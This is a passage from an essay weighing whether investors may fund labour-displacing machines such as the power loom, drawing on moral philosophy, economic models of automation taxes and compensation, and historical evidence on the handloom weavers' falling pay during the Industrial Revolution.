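The ex post version, by contrast, seems to ban every technology used by millions of people, because any such technology will seriously harm someone. Scanlon answered in 1998 that a rule against all risky activity would itself burden people's lives too heavily, so they could reasonably reject it as long as those who create the risk take proper care. He did not treat a complaint as weaker merely because the harm had been unlikely. He later moved towards the ex ante version.

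This disagreement matters to investors because some technologies have more predictable victims than others. Investors in power looms could have known which trade the looms would hurt, but investors in early electricity generation could not have listed the jobs it would end. The ex ante version is easier on the electricity investors, which is an awkward result if the technology with unpredictable effects ruins more people.

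### Spending a generation

The sociologist Peter Berger objected to governments that deliberately made one generation suffer for the next. *Pyramids of Sacrifice* (1974) compares their policies to the building of the great pyramid at Cholula in Mexico, where peasants laboured for rulers and priests who told them why the work was necessary. His modern examples were Brazil and China. Brazil's military government pursued fast growth while many poor people went hungry, and its defenders said the wealth would reach them eventually. Mao's government in China used terror to remake society and promised justice after the revolution. Berger rejected both programmes because nobody could guarantee the results that were supposed to justify the suffering. He wanted policymakers to begin with a "calculus of pain", working out who would suffer and how badly, and to consider what a policy would do to the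 beliefs and customs through which people make sense of their lives.

Berger's complaint applies more to governments than to the loom's investors. A government that pays for factories by holding down what poor people can eat is using their hunger to fund the factories, whereas the weavers' losses don't fund anything. But his point about certainty also applies to private investors, because the weavers' losses are near and easy to predict, while many of the gains that investors describe are decades away.

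Berger later wrote in *Underdevelopment Revisited* (1984), an essay for the magazine Commentary, that the success of East Asian economies had made him much more favourable to capitalist development. Their success is evidence that a country can industrialise quickly without sacrificing a generation, but it does not make the sacrifice acceptable where it does happen.

### Plans, pride and settled morals

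Disruption can also make it harder to lead an autonomous life, a loss that the weavers' lost wages don't measure. A person who leads such a life chooses goals and works towards them over many years, which is difficult if trades keep disappearing. *Creative destruction and the autonomous life* (2025), an article in the Journal of Business Ethics, argues that creative destruction, the process by which new products and firms replace old ones, drives economic growth but undermines people's ability to plan their lives. A society therefore seems to have to give up either growth or the ideal of autonomy. The article considers regulations that might protect people's plans and concludes that they fail. It instead proposes a new conception of autonomy that is compatible with creative destruction.

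The old ideal was probably too demanding, because wars, illness and bad harvests upset people's plans long before power looms did. Changing it may still look too convenient, since a new definition does nothing for a weaver who has lost a trade. But new technology also makes some plans possible, as the contraceptive pill did for women who wanted long careers. So the argument from planning counts most strongly against technologies that arrive fast and without warning, and hardly at all against those that give people more control over their lives.

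Work also gives people self-esteem, which Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, understand as pride in one's attainments or advantages. They describe four sources of it. A janitor may be proud of supporting a family, and a novelist may be proud of the admiration writers receive. Other people are proud of using a rare skill, as Sherlock Holmes is, or of serving a purpose such as curing patients. Cordasco and Véliz think AI could weaken all four sources, though people who simply enjoy using their skills would suffer least.

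Cordasco and Véliz nevertheless argue that keeping AI out of people's jobs would not save their self-esteem. Suppose a machine could clean better than a janitor, and the state could pay everyone a basic income. If the government kept the machine out for the janitor's sake, the janitor would know that the job survived as a favour. Similarly, a radiologist who knew that a machine found cancers more accurately could no longer take pride in being the person patients needed. Stopping AI development would avoid this, because nobody would know what the machines could have done. But Cordasco and Véliz consider that unrealistic while countries and companies compete, and they think it would give up too many benefits. They suggest that people could find self-esteem in games and in being good friends, parents and citizens, provided that the owners of AI do not keep most of the wealth.

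This is a good reply to anyone who wants to protect jobs mainly for the sake of pride. It works less well against a weaver with no other income, who has an excellent reason to want ten more years of wages, whatever the job does for self-esteem. It also does not remove the loss of pride. If Cordasco and Véliz are right, neither a protected job nor a basic income restores the janitor's pride in supporting a family, so the £100,000 understates what a weaver loses.

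Disruption can also leave people unsure what is right. Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, discusses the mechanical ventilator, which by the 1960s could keep some people with severe brain injuries breathing indefinitely. Doctors had sworn to preserve life, and neither they nor the patients' families knew whether it was right to switch the machine off, or to take a patient's organs to save someone else. Nickel considers the view that this uncertainty harmed doctors and families because they could not know their own obligations. He also considers the view that it did not harm them if the change turned out for the best, as it seems to have done once medicine settled on new rules that saved many lives.

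Nickel does not choose between the accounts. The first is easier to believe, at least for families who had to decide before there were any settled rules. The change may have been worth making because it led to better rules twenty years later, but those rules could not have helped someone sitting beside a hospital bed in 1965. Likewise, a good outcome may outweigh the weavers' losses, but they still suffered them.

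### Losing to a better competitor

Many defenders of new technology deny that the weavers have been wronged. Their best-known argument comes from the last chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill observed that anyone who succeeds in a crowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. Yet society, he argued, recognises "no right, either legal or moral, in the disappointed competitors" to escape this kind of suffering, and should step in only when the winner has used force, fraud or treachery. By this standard, a weaver whose customers switch to cheaper cloth has not been wronged.

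Nozick reached a similar conclusion from rights. His side constraints forbid anyone to attack, rob or defraud a person. They protect the weaver's body, house and loom, but they give the weaver no right to keep customers. Nozick thought it obvious that someone who goes to one cinema rather than the one next door doesn't have to justify the choice to the second owner. By the same reasoning, a buyer who switches to machine-made cloth owes the weaver no justification. This is awkward for opponents of the power loom who rely on the separateness of persons, because Nozick was one of that idea's strongest defenders.

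Mill's argument depends on the general interest, since he thought mankind does better when people pursue their aims without worrying about this kind of harm. So he cannot answer someone who doubts that the general interest justifies large losses to a few. Nozick's argument does not depend on the general interest, but it requires accepting that people have no claims on one another beyond those he lists.

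A third contractualist defence of competition is that a rule against taking another person's customers would trap everyone in their parents' trades. That includes most weavers' children, who could reasonably reject the rule. This is probably the best defence of allowing competition in general, but it doesn't show that the losers should get nothing.

Wong also doubts that any individual has wronged the displaced workers. Drawing on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, he treats lasting unemployment caused by new technology or by moving factories abroad as a structural injustice. It results from many people's ordinary choices, and usually no single person is to blame. But Wong thinks everyone who helps keep the process going shares responsibility for putting its effects right. This would include the loom's investors and, to a lesser extent, its buyers.

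### When a region or a life is lost

In Mill's examples, people lose one contest while others remain open. In a valley where every family weaves, the loom closes nearly all the others too. The baker and the schoolteacher lose their living although they never competed with a machine, and a weaver who wants to leave may find nobody to buy the house. Because Mill's rule depends on the general interest, lasting damage of this kind counts against applying it here. He argued similarly in his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that legislators should slow the spread of machinery if it seriously reduced the funds available to pay workers. He described the workers it displaced as "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity".

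Nozick's argument does not weaken as the losses grow. If one weaver has no right to customers, neither does a whole valley of weavers. Anyone who thinks that ruining a region needs a stronger justification than ruining one business has a reason to doubt his theory. The reply about past gains still has some force, because many industrial towns would not exist without an earlier disruption, but it justifies no more than a fair share of the losses. The ex ante defence is weak here, since everyone can see in advance which valley will lose. Neighbours also lose their incomes together, so they cannot help one another.

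The arguments change more when the losses include deaths. Neither Mill nor Nozick defends a factory owner whose boiler kills workers or whose waste poisons a river, because Mill's exception covers only fair contests and Nozick's constraints protect the victims. But Nozick's constraints do not protect a weaver's child who goes hungry because customers have bought cloth elsewhere, since nobody has touched the family or its property. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that large famines can happen without anyone violating property rights. A moral theory therefore seems incomplete if it requires only that everyone's property be safe.

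The ex ante defence can justify a technology that kills some people, if the risk is small and the people who bear it also benefit. Suppose a disease kills one person in a thousand, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one person in a million. Among ten million people, the vaccine saves 10,000 and kills ten. It improves everyone's chance of surviving, so nobody has a reason beforehand to reject it. The ex post version need not forbid it either, because the ten who die have no stronger complaint than the 10,000 who would otherwise have died. Both versions rule out a factory that poisons its neighbours' water to make cheap cloth for distant buyers, because the neighbours bear the risk without sharing the benefit.

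## The argument for funding on conditions

In *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the economist Korinek asks whether it is right to introduce technologies that lead to job losses. He expects most economists to say yes immediately, because saving labour frees it for something more useful, and ethicists to say no, because of the misery of the people laid off. After some reflection, he thinks, economists would admit that workers cannot fully insure themselves against losing a job, and that a job also brings company, status and a sense of purpose, which nobody can buy separately. Ethicists would admit that the long-term gains matter too. He thinks both might then accept the technology, provided that society looks after the people who lose by it and does not leave the choice of inventions entirely to the market.

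Someone who takes this middle position would fund the loom on two conditions. First, people must have some say in the direction technology takes, which means asking whether a different machine could give buyers cheap cloth and still leave weavers with work. Second, somebody must compensate the weavers who are still worse off.

### Machines that replace workers and machines that need them

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson criticise what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology raises wages automatically because more productive firms compete to hire people. The belief is wrong because employers hire for what one more worker would add, and that can fall while output per worker rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 yards of cloth a day, and an eleventh would make another ten. The owner then buys machines that let two people make 200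 yards. Output per worker has risen from 10 yards to 100, but a third person may have no machine to run and so add nothing, which gives the owner no reason to bid up wages. Acemoglu and Johnson think this is roughly what happened to the hand-weavers, because the power loom took their work and no new tasks appeared for them.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) classify technologies by how they affect the value of workers' expertise. Most of their examples come from electrical work.

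| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at the tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Improves a machine already in use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Takes over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A blood oximeter | Newcomers gain, experts may lose |
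| Creates new tasks that need new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Rises |

The first two rows are uncertain because faster work lowers prices. If the number of cable installations doesn't rise enough to make up for the lower price, electricians earn less. Only the last row is clearly good for workers, and its effect is large. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But much of the new work has required far more formal education, so most of it has not gone to the less educated workers whom automation displaced. A country could therefore choose its technologies well and still leave displaced workers poor.

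Shared gains also depend on workers' power. Johnson told MIT Sloan that past automation came with new tasks and with "sufficient countervailing power in society". Acemoglu and colleagues compare two apps that seem technically similar. One guides cleaners, many of them disabled, through their work and helps them solve problems. Amazon uses the other to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The researchers think the apps differ because the employers want different things, and they cannot say whether the first employer will eventually find it more profitable to behave like the second. An investor who backs the cleaners' app for good reasons cannot prevent that change unless the workers have some power over the employer.

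Firms may neglect technologies that help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the leading companies see more profit in automating expertise than in creating new tasks, that research tends to continue along established paths, and that many AI researchers aim above all to build machines that outdo people at everything. Korinek notes more generally that economists can prove markets use existing resources efficiently under ideal conditions, but that the proof does not cover which inventions people will develop.

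### Choosing the direction

Steering means using taxes, rules or funding choices to change which technologies get built and how fast. Preventing a loss this way can be cheaper than compensating people for it afterwards, because collecting taxes and paying benefits waste money. If a government could compensate every loser without this waste, it would have little reason to steer. It could let inventors build whatever raised output most and then share the proceeds.

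Suppose an engineer designs a second loom that works best with a skilled weaver. It displaces only 500 weavers, but saves each buyer £4 a year instead of £5. The original loom gives buyers £250 million and costs weavers £100 million, while the second gives buyers £200 million and costs weavers £50 million, so the net gain is £150 million either way. But suppose every £100 of compensation costs taxpayers £130. Once the weavers are compensated, the net gain falls to £120 million for the original loom and £135 million for the second. The case for the second loom gets stronger as the system of compensation gets worse.

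Korinek and Stiglitz reach the same conclusion using a formal model in *Steering Technological Progress* (2026). They judge an innovation by how far it complements labour, how well paid the affected workers are, and how large a share labour has in producing the goods involved. In their model, as machines make labour less valuable, steering at first does more good, but past a certain point too little labour income is left to protect, and governments do better to concentrate on redistribution. In a 2021 version, they give intelligent assistants as an example of a technology that favours workers. A navigation app, for instance, helps an inexperienced driver, while a driverless car replaces the driver.

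Governments can steer technology through the research they fund and the taxes they set. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* suggests teaching entrepreneurs how their design choices affect jobs, and points out that tax systems often tax labour most heavily, which encourages firms to replace people with machines. Acemoglu and colleagues would also change the tax code, direct public money towards health care and education, and give workers some legal protection for expertise that firms copy. Private investors can choose technologies that help workers over ones that replace them, and foundations can fund the first kind if no firm wants to build it.

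This argument assumes that people can tell in advance which technologies will help workers, which the economist Joshua Gans, among others, doubts. Ride-hailing illustrates the difficulty. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their pay fell relative to the average. The apps let in many newcomers, which hurt experienced drivers, and driverless cars may now displace both groups. An investor looking at the first apps could hardly have foreseen all of these effects.

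But some cases, such as the power loom, are much easier. A government can also stop taxing labour more heavily than machines without predicting anything about a particular machine, and it can change a tax as evidence comes in. Gans's doubt is a stronger objection to having officials pick good inventions one by one.

### How large a tax and how long a delay

Economists have tried to calculate how far governments should discourage automation. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, by Costinot and Werning, models a government that cannot identify and directly compensate each person who loses out, but can tax income and the firms that use the new technology. A robot tax protects the wages of people who compete with robots, but it makes production more expensive. The best rate therefore depends on how much robots change wages at each level of income, which economists can estimate from past data.

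Costinot and Werning recommended a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022). On a £100,000 robot that is £1,000 to £3,700, too little to stop many purchases. The tax is small partly because income taxes already redistribute some of the gains. It might fall as robots spread, because each additional robot would then change wages less. Costinot and Werning relied partly on a study of American workplaces from 1990 to 2007, in which one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4%. These results come from industrial robots, however, and AI may affect wages quite differently.

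Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, find a reason to slow automation that does not depend on caring about inequality. In their model, a firm decides how much to automate by adding up its future profits, discounted at the market interest rate. At a rate of 3%, the firm values £100 now the same as £103 next year. A displaced worker who expects to earn more in a few years would like to borrow in the meantime, but has no savings and cannot get a loan, and so might give up £130 next year for £100 today. The firm ignores this, so it automates too fast and cuts workers' incomes when they most need the money. The government should therefore slow automation while people are changing jobs and leave it alone afterwards.

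The result assumes that displaced workers have no shares to sell, get only occasional chances to change occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and permanently lose some productivity when they switch. It also assumes that the government can tax automation and help people find work, but cannot pay displaced workers enough to remove their need to borrow. If the government could, this argument for a tax would not hold.

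Beraja and Zorzi then fitted a fuller version of the model to American data, including wages by occupation since 1980. The best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over ten years, and falls to roughly zero in year 25. With this tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level, instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The tax is therefore not a Pareto improvement, although Beraja and Zorzi show that in principle a government could achieve one by combining it with the right help for people changing jobs.

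Beraja and Zorzi estimate the overall gain at 0.20%, but they put it at 4% in an earlier draft, so neither estimate is very reliable. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, also recommend temporary taxes to slow change, because workers who need time to adjust suffer less when it is gradual.

### Why anybody should pay

Korinek thinks that displaced workers "were sacrificed for the sake of economic efficiency" and that society therefore owes them something. "Sacrificed", a word Mill also used, is a little too strong for a side effect. But society can owe people something without having used them. If a million people choose a change that makes them better off and ruins a thousand others, it seems reasonable to expect the million to give up some of their gain.

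In *Automation, unemployment, and insurance*, the philosopher Tom Parr (2022) offers a way to work out how much protection people are owed, building on Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair insurance market. In this imaginary market, everyone has the same amount to spend and knows how common a misfortune is, but nobody knows their own chance of suffering it. People are entitled to at least the protection they would have bought. In the loom example, full cover would cost each person about £100, their expected loss, plus the insurer's expenses. Most people would probably pay that for a machine that saves them £250.

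The ex ante defence of the loom excused the weaver's loss on the grounds that people did not know who would lose. Parr uses the same ignorance to decide what the loser should receive. Parr's argument is more convincing because the weaver receives actual money, even though the choice that justifies the payment is hypothetical.

Parr prefers this to Rawls's difference principle partly because Rawls gives too little guidance. Suppose a government can afford either retraining, which gives displaced workers better positions, or higher benefits, which give them more income. Rawls supplies no scale for comparing the two. Parr asks what people would have chosen. He expects most to want more than cash, because they also value using a skill, having colleagues and earning other people's approval, and so to choose retraining and policies that create jobs. The government can then provide these without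 deciding for itself that work makes for a good life.

Parr doubts that many people would choose to tax automation unless it were happening far faster than in 2022, because the premium would include all the benefits they gave up. He is probably right about a heavy or permanent tax, but it is less clear that people would refuse a small temporary one like Beraja and Zorzi's, which costs other workers 0.19%. Parr also accepts that governments would have to rely on averages. A 58-year-old weaver who would have chosen a pension might therefore get a training course.

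*Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards* (Nye, 2020) argues that people with very different politics should all agree to help displaced workers. Rawls's followers should agree because these workers are among the worst off. People with moderate views should agree because they already think it right to make someone prevent a great harm when doing so takes only a small sacrifice. Nye imagines a man who will not get his feet wet to save a drowning child, and a distant onlooker who threatens to ruin the man's $200 shoes unless he saves the child. Nye argues that most people would approve of the threat, and that taxing high earners a little to prevent severe hardship is similar.

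Nozick is the difficult case, since he thought taxation beyond the needs of a minimal state violated people's rights. Nye replies that Nozick also required people to put past injustices right. Some displaced workers would be less vulnerable if their ancestors had not been enslaved or driven off their land. Governments also paid for much AI research out of workers' taxes, which on Nozick's view they had no right to collect for that purpose. Nozick accepted that past injustices might justify a larger state for a while. Nye also draws on John Locke, who allowed people to claim unowned things if they left enough for others. If five people are shipwrecked, the first to reach an island may not claim all of it and let the others ashore only as slaves.

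The argument from Locke supports less than the weavers want. Nye uses it to protect people from destitution, so a weaver whose income falls by half but who can still eat gets nothing. The argument from past injustice depends on a history that, as Nye admits, nobody can fully reconstruct. His case is strong for a decent minimum and much weaker for replacing the whole £100,000. On all these theories, the duty falls mainly on society or on people who have done well, and the people who funded the machine have no special duty.

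### What governments have actually paid

As their pay fell, the handloom weavers petitioned Parliament for more than thirty years, usually for a legal minimum rate. The Commons turned down a minimum wage bill in 1808. A year later it voted £10,000 to Edmund Cartwright, who had patented a power loom. In 1811 a committee told the weavers that Parliament could not interfere with freedom of trade without harming everyone's prosperity, and in 1813 Parliament repealed the old law that let magistrates fix wages. In the 1830s another committee supported the weavers, but the Commons rejected the resulting bill. A royal commission in 1841 also rejected wage regulation and thought weavers should keep their children out of the trade.

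Opponents of a minimum rate had a point, because it would have made handwoven cloth more expensive and helped power looms replace it sooner. That objection doesn't apply to paying the weavers out of taxes, and Parliament knew how to compensate people. When it abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million for slave owners and gave the enslaved people nothing. Slave owners had influence in Parliament, while most weavers could not vote. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's claim that whether the gains are shared depends on power.

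In 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to compensate workers who lost their jobs to imports, though no group of workers qualified until 1969. The programme pays for retraining and extends unemployment benefits while people train. It doesn't cover workers who lose their jobs to machines.

Evaluations of the programme have reached different results. In 2012, researchers at the firm Mathematica found that participants earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year after losing their jobs than similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. But participants may have had worse prospects to begin with. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) used a better comparison. Government investigators decide whether a group of workers qualifies, and some are more lenient than others. Because investigators are assigned almost at random, Hyman could compare similar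 workers whose cases went to lenient and strict ones. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end.

The programme also includes wage insurance for some workers aged 50 or over. If the new job pays less than $50,000, it covers half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who goes from $45,000 to $35,000 gets $5,000 a year. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024), compares people just above and just below the age limit. Eligible workers found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the government recovered the cost because they paid more tax and received less in benefits. That is an excellent result for a small programme. In the loom example, the same rules would give each weaver about £10,000, a tenth of the loss.

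Beraja and Zorzi calculated that matching the benefit of their tax would require about $20,000 in government wage supplements for the average worker whose job is automated, at a total cost orders of magnitude above the programme's budget. Congress instead let the programme's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022.

So history gives a good deal of support to the objection that governments promise compensation and do not pay it. A supporter of the middle position can reply that the payment should be set up before the technology spreads. Investors can't do this alone, since their whole profit from the loom would cover less than 6% of the weavers' loss. But they can support the necessary taxes, or at least not lobby against them, and they can refuse to invest when nobody is likely to pay. Funding power looms in 1809, after Parliament had turned the weavers down, would have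 violated one of the two conditions.

### Proposals for a world with less work

Retraining and wage insurance help only if there are jobs to go to. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which AI can do every essential task better than people. In their model, workers keep a stable share of income while AI is only a tool. Once AI can replace them everywhere, the computers and robots it runs on become the scarce resource, and nearly all income eventually goes to their owners.

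Ownership is much less equal than the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. They conclude that only policies that reach the owners' income will keep inequality down. Examples are universal basic capital, which gives everybody a stake in the machines, and a universal basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. Either policy would be harder in a country whose AI belongs to foreign companies, because much of the income would leave the country.

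Sam Altman, an investor who co-founded OpenAI, proposed a similar scheme, the "American Equity Fund", in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). Each year, large companies would pay 2.5% of their market value in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of private land. Every adult would get an equal payment in cash and shares, which Altman estimated at about $13,500 a year within a decade. This is more specific than Khosla's hope that voters will share the gains, but it still needs Congress to act. Equal payments would also leave unequal losses in place. Someone who lost a $60,000 job would get back less than a quarter of that salary, and a neighbour who lost nothing would get the same payment.

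Altman also helped fund a test of cash payments. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. Those who received the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less. This modest reduction might not matter in an economy with too few jobs, but in today's economy it is a drawback of the payments.

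### Whether the conditions cost too much growth

Cowen would object that taxes on machines make everybody's descendants poorer. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* gives this objection some support. In its model of the American economy, workers themselves do best if the government lowers both taxes on capital and transfers while automation spreads. But they gain only 0.7%, and entrepreneurs gain 21.6%. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, the best policy is to raise taxes during this period. Which policy is better probably depends a good deal on how many displaced workers run short of money and for how long.

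Cowen's argument is about growth rates, which a temporary tax does not necessarily change. Beraja and Zorzi's tax disappears by about year 25, so the economy reaches the same level of automation some years later. That loss does not compound over a century as the loss from a permanently lower growth rate would. It could compound if slowing the spread of automation also discouraged inventors, but their model does not show whether it would. The tax to compensate the weavers would also end, after about 25 years if the government borrows at 3%.

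Delaying a technology to protect the people it would harm also makes everyone wait for it, including those who need it most. Compensating the people harmed spreads the cost among taxpayers instead. If a new drug would save many lives but close the clinics that now treat the disease, the government should compensate the clinics' staff and let the drug go ahead.

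## The Industrial Revolution: how long workers waited

British workers waited decades for the Industrial Revolution to make them much better off, and people on different sides of the debate about new technology cite this period. Arnold Carton, a retired teacher, used it to question optimistic forecasts about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels’ Pause* (Slugger O'Toole, 2026). ITIF (2020), an American think tank that promotes innovation, used newer figures for the same period to answer people who doubt that technology helps ordinary workers.

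Carton's figures come from *Engels' pause* (2009), in which the economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning what a wage will buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Allen named these decades after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. By 1900, on these figures, a wage bought about 2.5 times as much as in 1780, and a worker produced about 2.8 times as much.

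### Why profits rose first

Allen thinks the pause happened because Britain was short of capital. New techniques let each worker produce more, but they required investment in machines and in the mills, houses and streets that went with them. Employers could not easily use more workers in place of capital. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.2 in 1810, when a common textbook assumption is 1. The owners of scarce capital could therefore earn more from it. Their yearly return rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, and profits rose from about 20% of national income to over 40%.

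Those profits paid for the next round of investment. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all the saving came from property owners. He estimates that landlords saved 13.8% of their rents and capitalists 19.6% of their profits. With his income shares, these rates imply that investment rose from 7.6% of national income in 1800 to 9.3% in 1840, because a larger share of income went to capitalists, who saved at the highest rate. By about 1850 there was enough capital to match the new techniques, and from then on wages rose with productivity.

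Allen concludes that the inequality was part of the growth, because if wages had kept up with output, capitalists would have had less to save and the new techniques would have spread more slowly. One piece of evidence for his model is that it reproduced the timing of the pause in wage growth between 1770 and 1860, although he set it up using income shares for only those two years. But his conclusion depends on who did the saving. The model leaves out foreign lenders and governments that tax rents to build houses and drains. A country with either might get its capital without decades of flat wages.

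If Allen is right, flat wages between 1800 and 1840 left more profit to invest, and that investment raised the wages of later workers. So the workers of those decades have a stronger complaint than the weavers in the loom example, whose losses funded nothing. Peter Berger condemned a similar sacrifice in Brazil, although nobody planned the one in Britain.

### Crafts's reply

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argued that Allen had overstated the gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages. Allen's own method gives a rise in output per worker of 39%, not 46%, and his preferred price index gives a rise in real wages of 18%, not 12%. Crafts then used newer estimates of national output, which show that output per worker rose by about 16% and real earnings by about 12% between 1770 and 1820. By 1840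 the figures were 44% and 27%, and by 1850 they were 54% and 49%. Workers therefore gained little in the first fifty years mainly because output per worker grew slowly.

The famous inventions took a long time to have a large effect on the economy. In 1830 all the steam engines in Britain supplied only about 165,000 horsepower, and steam had its largest effect on productivity after 1850, nearly a century after James Watt's patent. In 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only about 13% of workers. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) also finds gradual change, estimating that English productivity grew by 2% a decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% a decade between 1810 and 1860.

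Crafts also denies that workers' share of national income fell. He points out that wages can rise relative to the price of what workers make without rising relative to the price of what they eat. Cotton cloth became much cheaper and Britain exported a great deal of it, while workers spent most of their money on food. To find labour's share, he compares wages with the price of everything the country produced. On this measure, workers received about 56% of national income in 1800 and 60% in 1860. Allen had estimated that the share fell from 56% to 44%, but his later work, based on tables of how many families belonged to each class, put it at about 57% in both 1798 and 1846. In Crafts's figures, profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but at the expense of landlords' rents.

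On this account, the moral complaint is weaker, because the workers' wait did not fund the factories and the old rich lost the most to the industrialists. Crafts's evidence on shares is the better of the two, partly because Allen's later estimates agree with it. But workers' lives were just as hard either way, and a family that spent most of its income on food gained very little from cheap cloth sold abroad.

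### The price of bread

Crafts and Allen both start from the money wages that Charles Feinstein collected. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates much larger gains in real earnings, and Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf's estimates are in between. Crafts gives these estimates of how much real earnings rose between 1780 and 1840, while output per worker rose by about 39%.

| Estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
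|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's wages with Allen's prices | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Clark's figure implies that there was no pause and that wages grew faster than output. Clark and Feinstein find similar money wages but disagree about prices, especially the price of bread, the largest item in a poor family's budget.

Recorded bread prices were low compared with wheat prices in the 1770s and 1780s. Clark thought this meant the bread was poor, so he estimated the price of good bread from the price of wheat. This raises prices in the early years, so they rise less afterwards and the buying power of wages seems to grow more. Allen argued in *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) that the recorded prices were for a standard loaf whose quality the law defined, and that customers could avoid a bad baker. Bread could also have become cheaper because millers had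 improved their methods and a 1757 reform had ended a period of generous margins for bakers. Clark had also given bread and flour only 18.5% of the family budget, partly because of a political pamphlet from 1734, while Feinstein gave them about 30%. Clark later raised the weight but kept his bread prices.

Allen's argument is stronger because he uses prices that people actually paid. His combined index, which keeps some of Clark's improvements, is much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's. The disagreement is also narrower than the table suggests. All three historians find that real wages barely rose before 1815. From 1815 to 1851, Clark finds a rise of 51%, Allen 25% and Feinstein 21%. Even by Clark's estimates, people who started work in the 1780s waited a long time for real wages to rise much.

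Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

### What wages leave out

Humphries and Weisdorf studied workers paid by the year, while most earlier historians had used daily rates. They found that incomes had been growing since the late sixteenth century because people worked more days each year. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, objects that they ignore unpaid work. Peasants who did 150 days of paid work also farmed their own land and made things at home, so part of the longer working year may only have replaced that labour. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the industrial period look better. If people earned more by working more days,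 the extra income did not come from machines. The extra days may also account for part of the rise in output per worker, as Allen admits.

Evidence on heights, food and death rates is less favourable than most wage series. Children who eat badly or are often ill tend to become shorter adults, and *The Race Between Population and Technology* (Crafts and Mills, 2020) reports that recent reviews find declining heights in this period. It also reports that food supplies per person probably fell somewhat and that the growth of towns raised death rates.

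Manchester quadrupled in size between 1801 and 1851, and in parts of it 33 privies served more than 7,000 people. Cholera, typhoid and tuberculosis spread through the new towns, where death rates rose from the 1820s. But nationally, death rates had been falling since about 1780, largely because people learned to control epidemic diseases, above all smallpox through vaccination. This improvement had little to do with factories, and people who moved to factory towns missed part of it.

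Many of the people who suffered these harms were children. Humphries documented a surge in child labour among those born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. The defence that adults accept the risks of a changing economy does not apply to these children. Child labour also makes the wage figures harder to interpret, since a family could keep up its income by sending its children to work.

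### The handloom weavers

Averages don't show the worst losses. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) collects what historians know about the handloom weavers who made cotton cloth. The table shows their weekly pay in old pence (240 to the pound).

| Year | Handloom weavers | Weavers in factories | Handloom weaver's weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | few | 240d |
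| 1820 | 240,000 | 11,000 | 99d |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 56,000 | 75d |

In 1806 a handloom weaver earned twice as much as a worker in a cotton factory. By 1820 factory workers still earned about 124d, and the weaver earned a fifth less than they did. Near the Lancashire town of Colne, a family of six could earn 52 shillings a week in 1814, which left about 47 after loom repairs, rent and similar expenses. In 1833 it could earn 12 shillings, which left less than 8. According to evidence given to a parliamentary committee, a week's earnings bought about 281 pounds of flour, meat and other basic foods around 1800 and about 103 pounds in the early 1820s. Weavers had once lived well on a four-day week, but by the 1830s many worked fourteen hours a day or more, six days a week. Only about 40,000 handloom weavers were left in 1850, and 3,000 in 1862.

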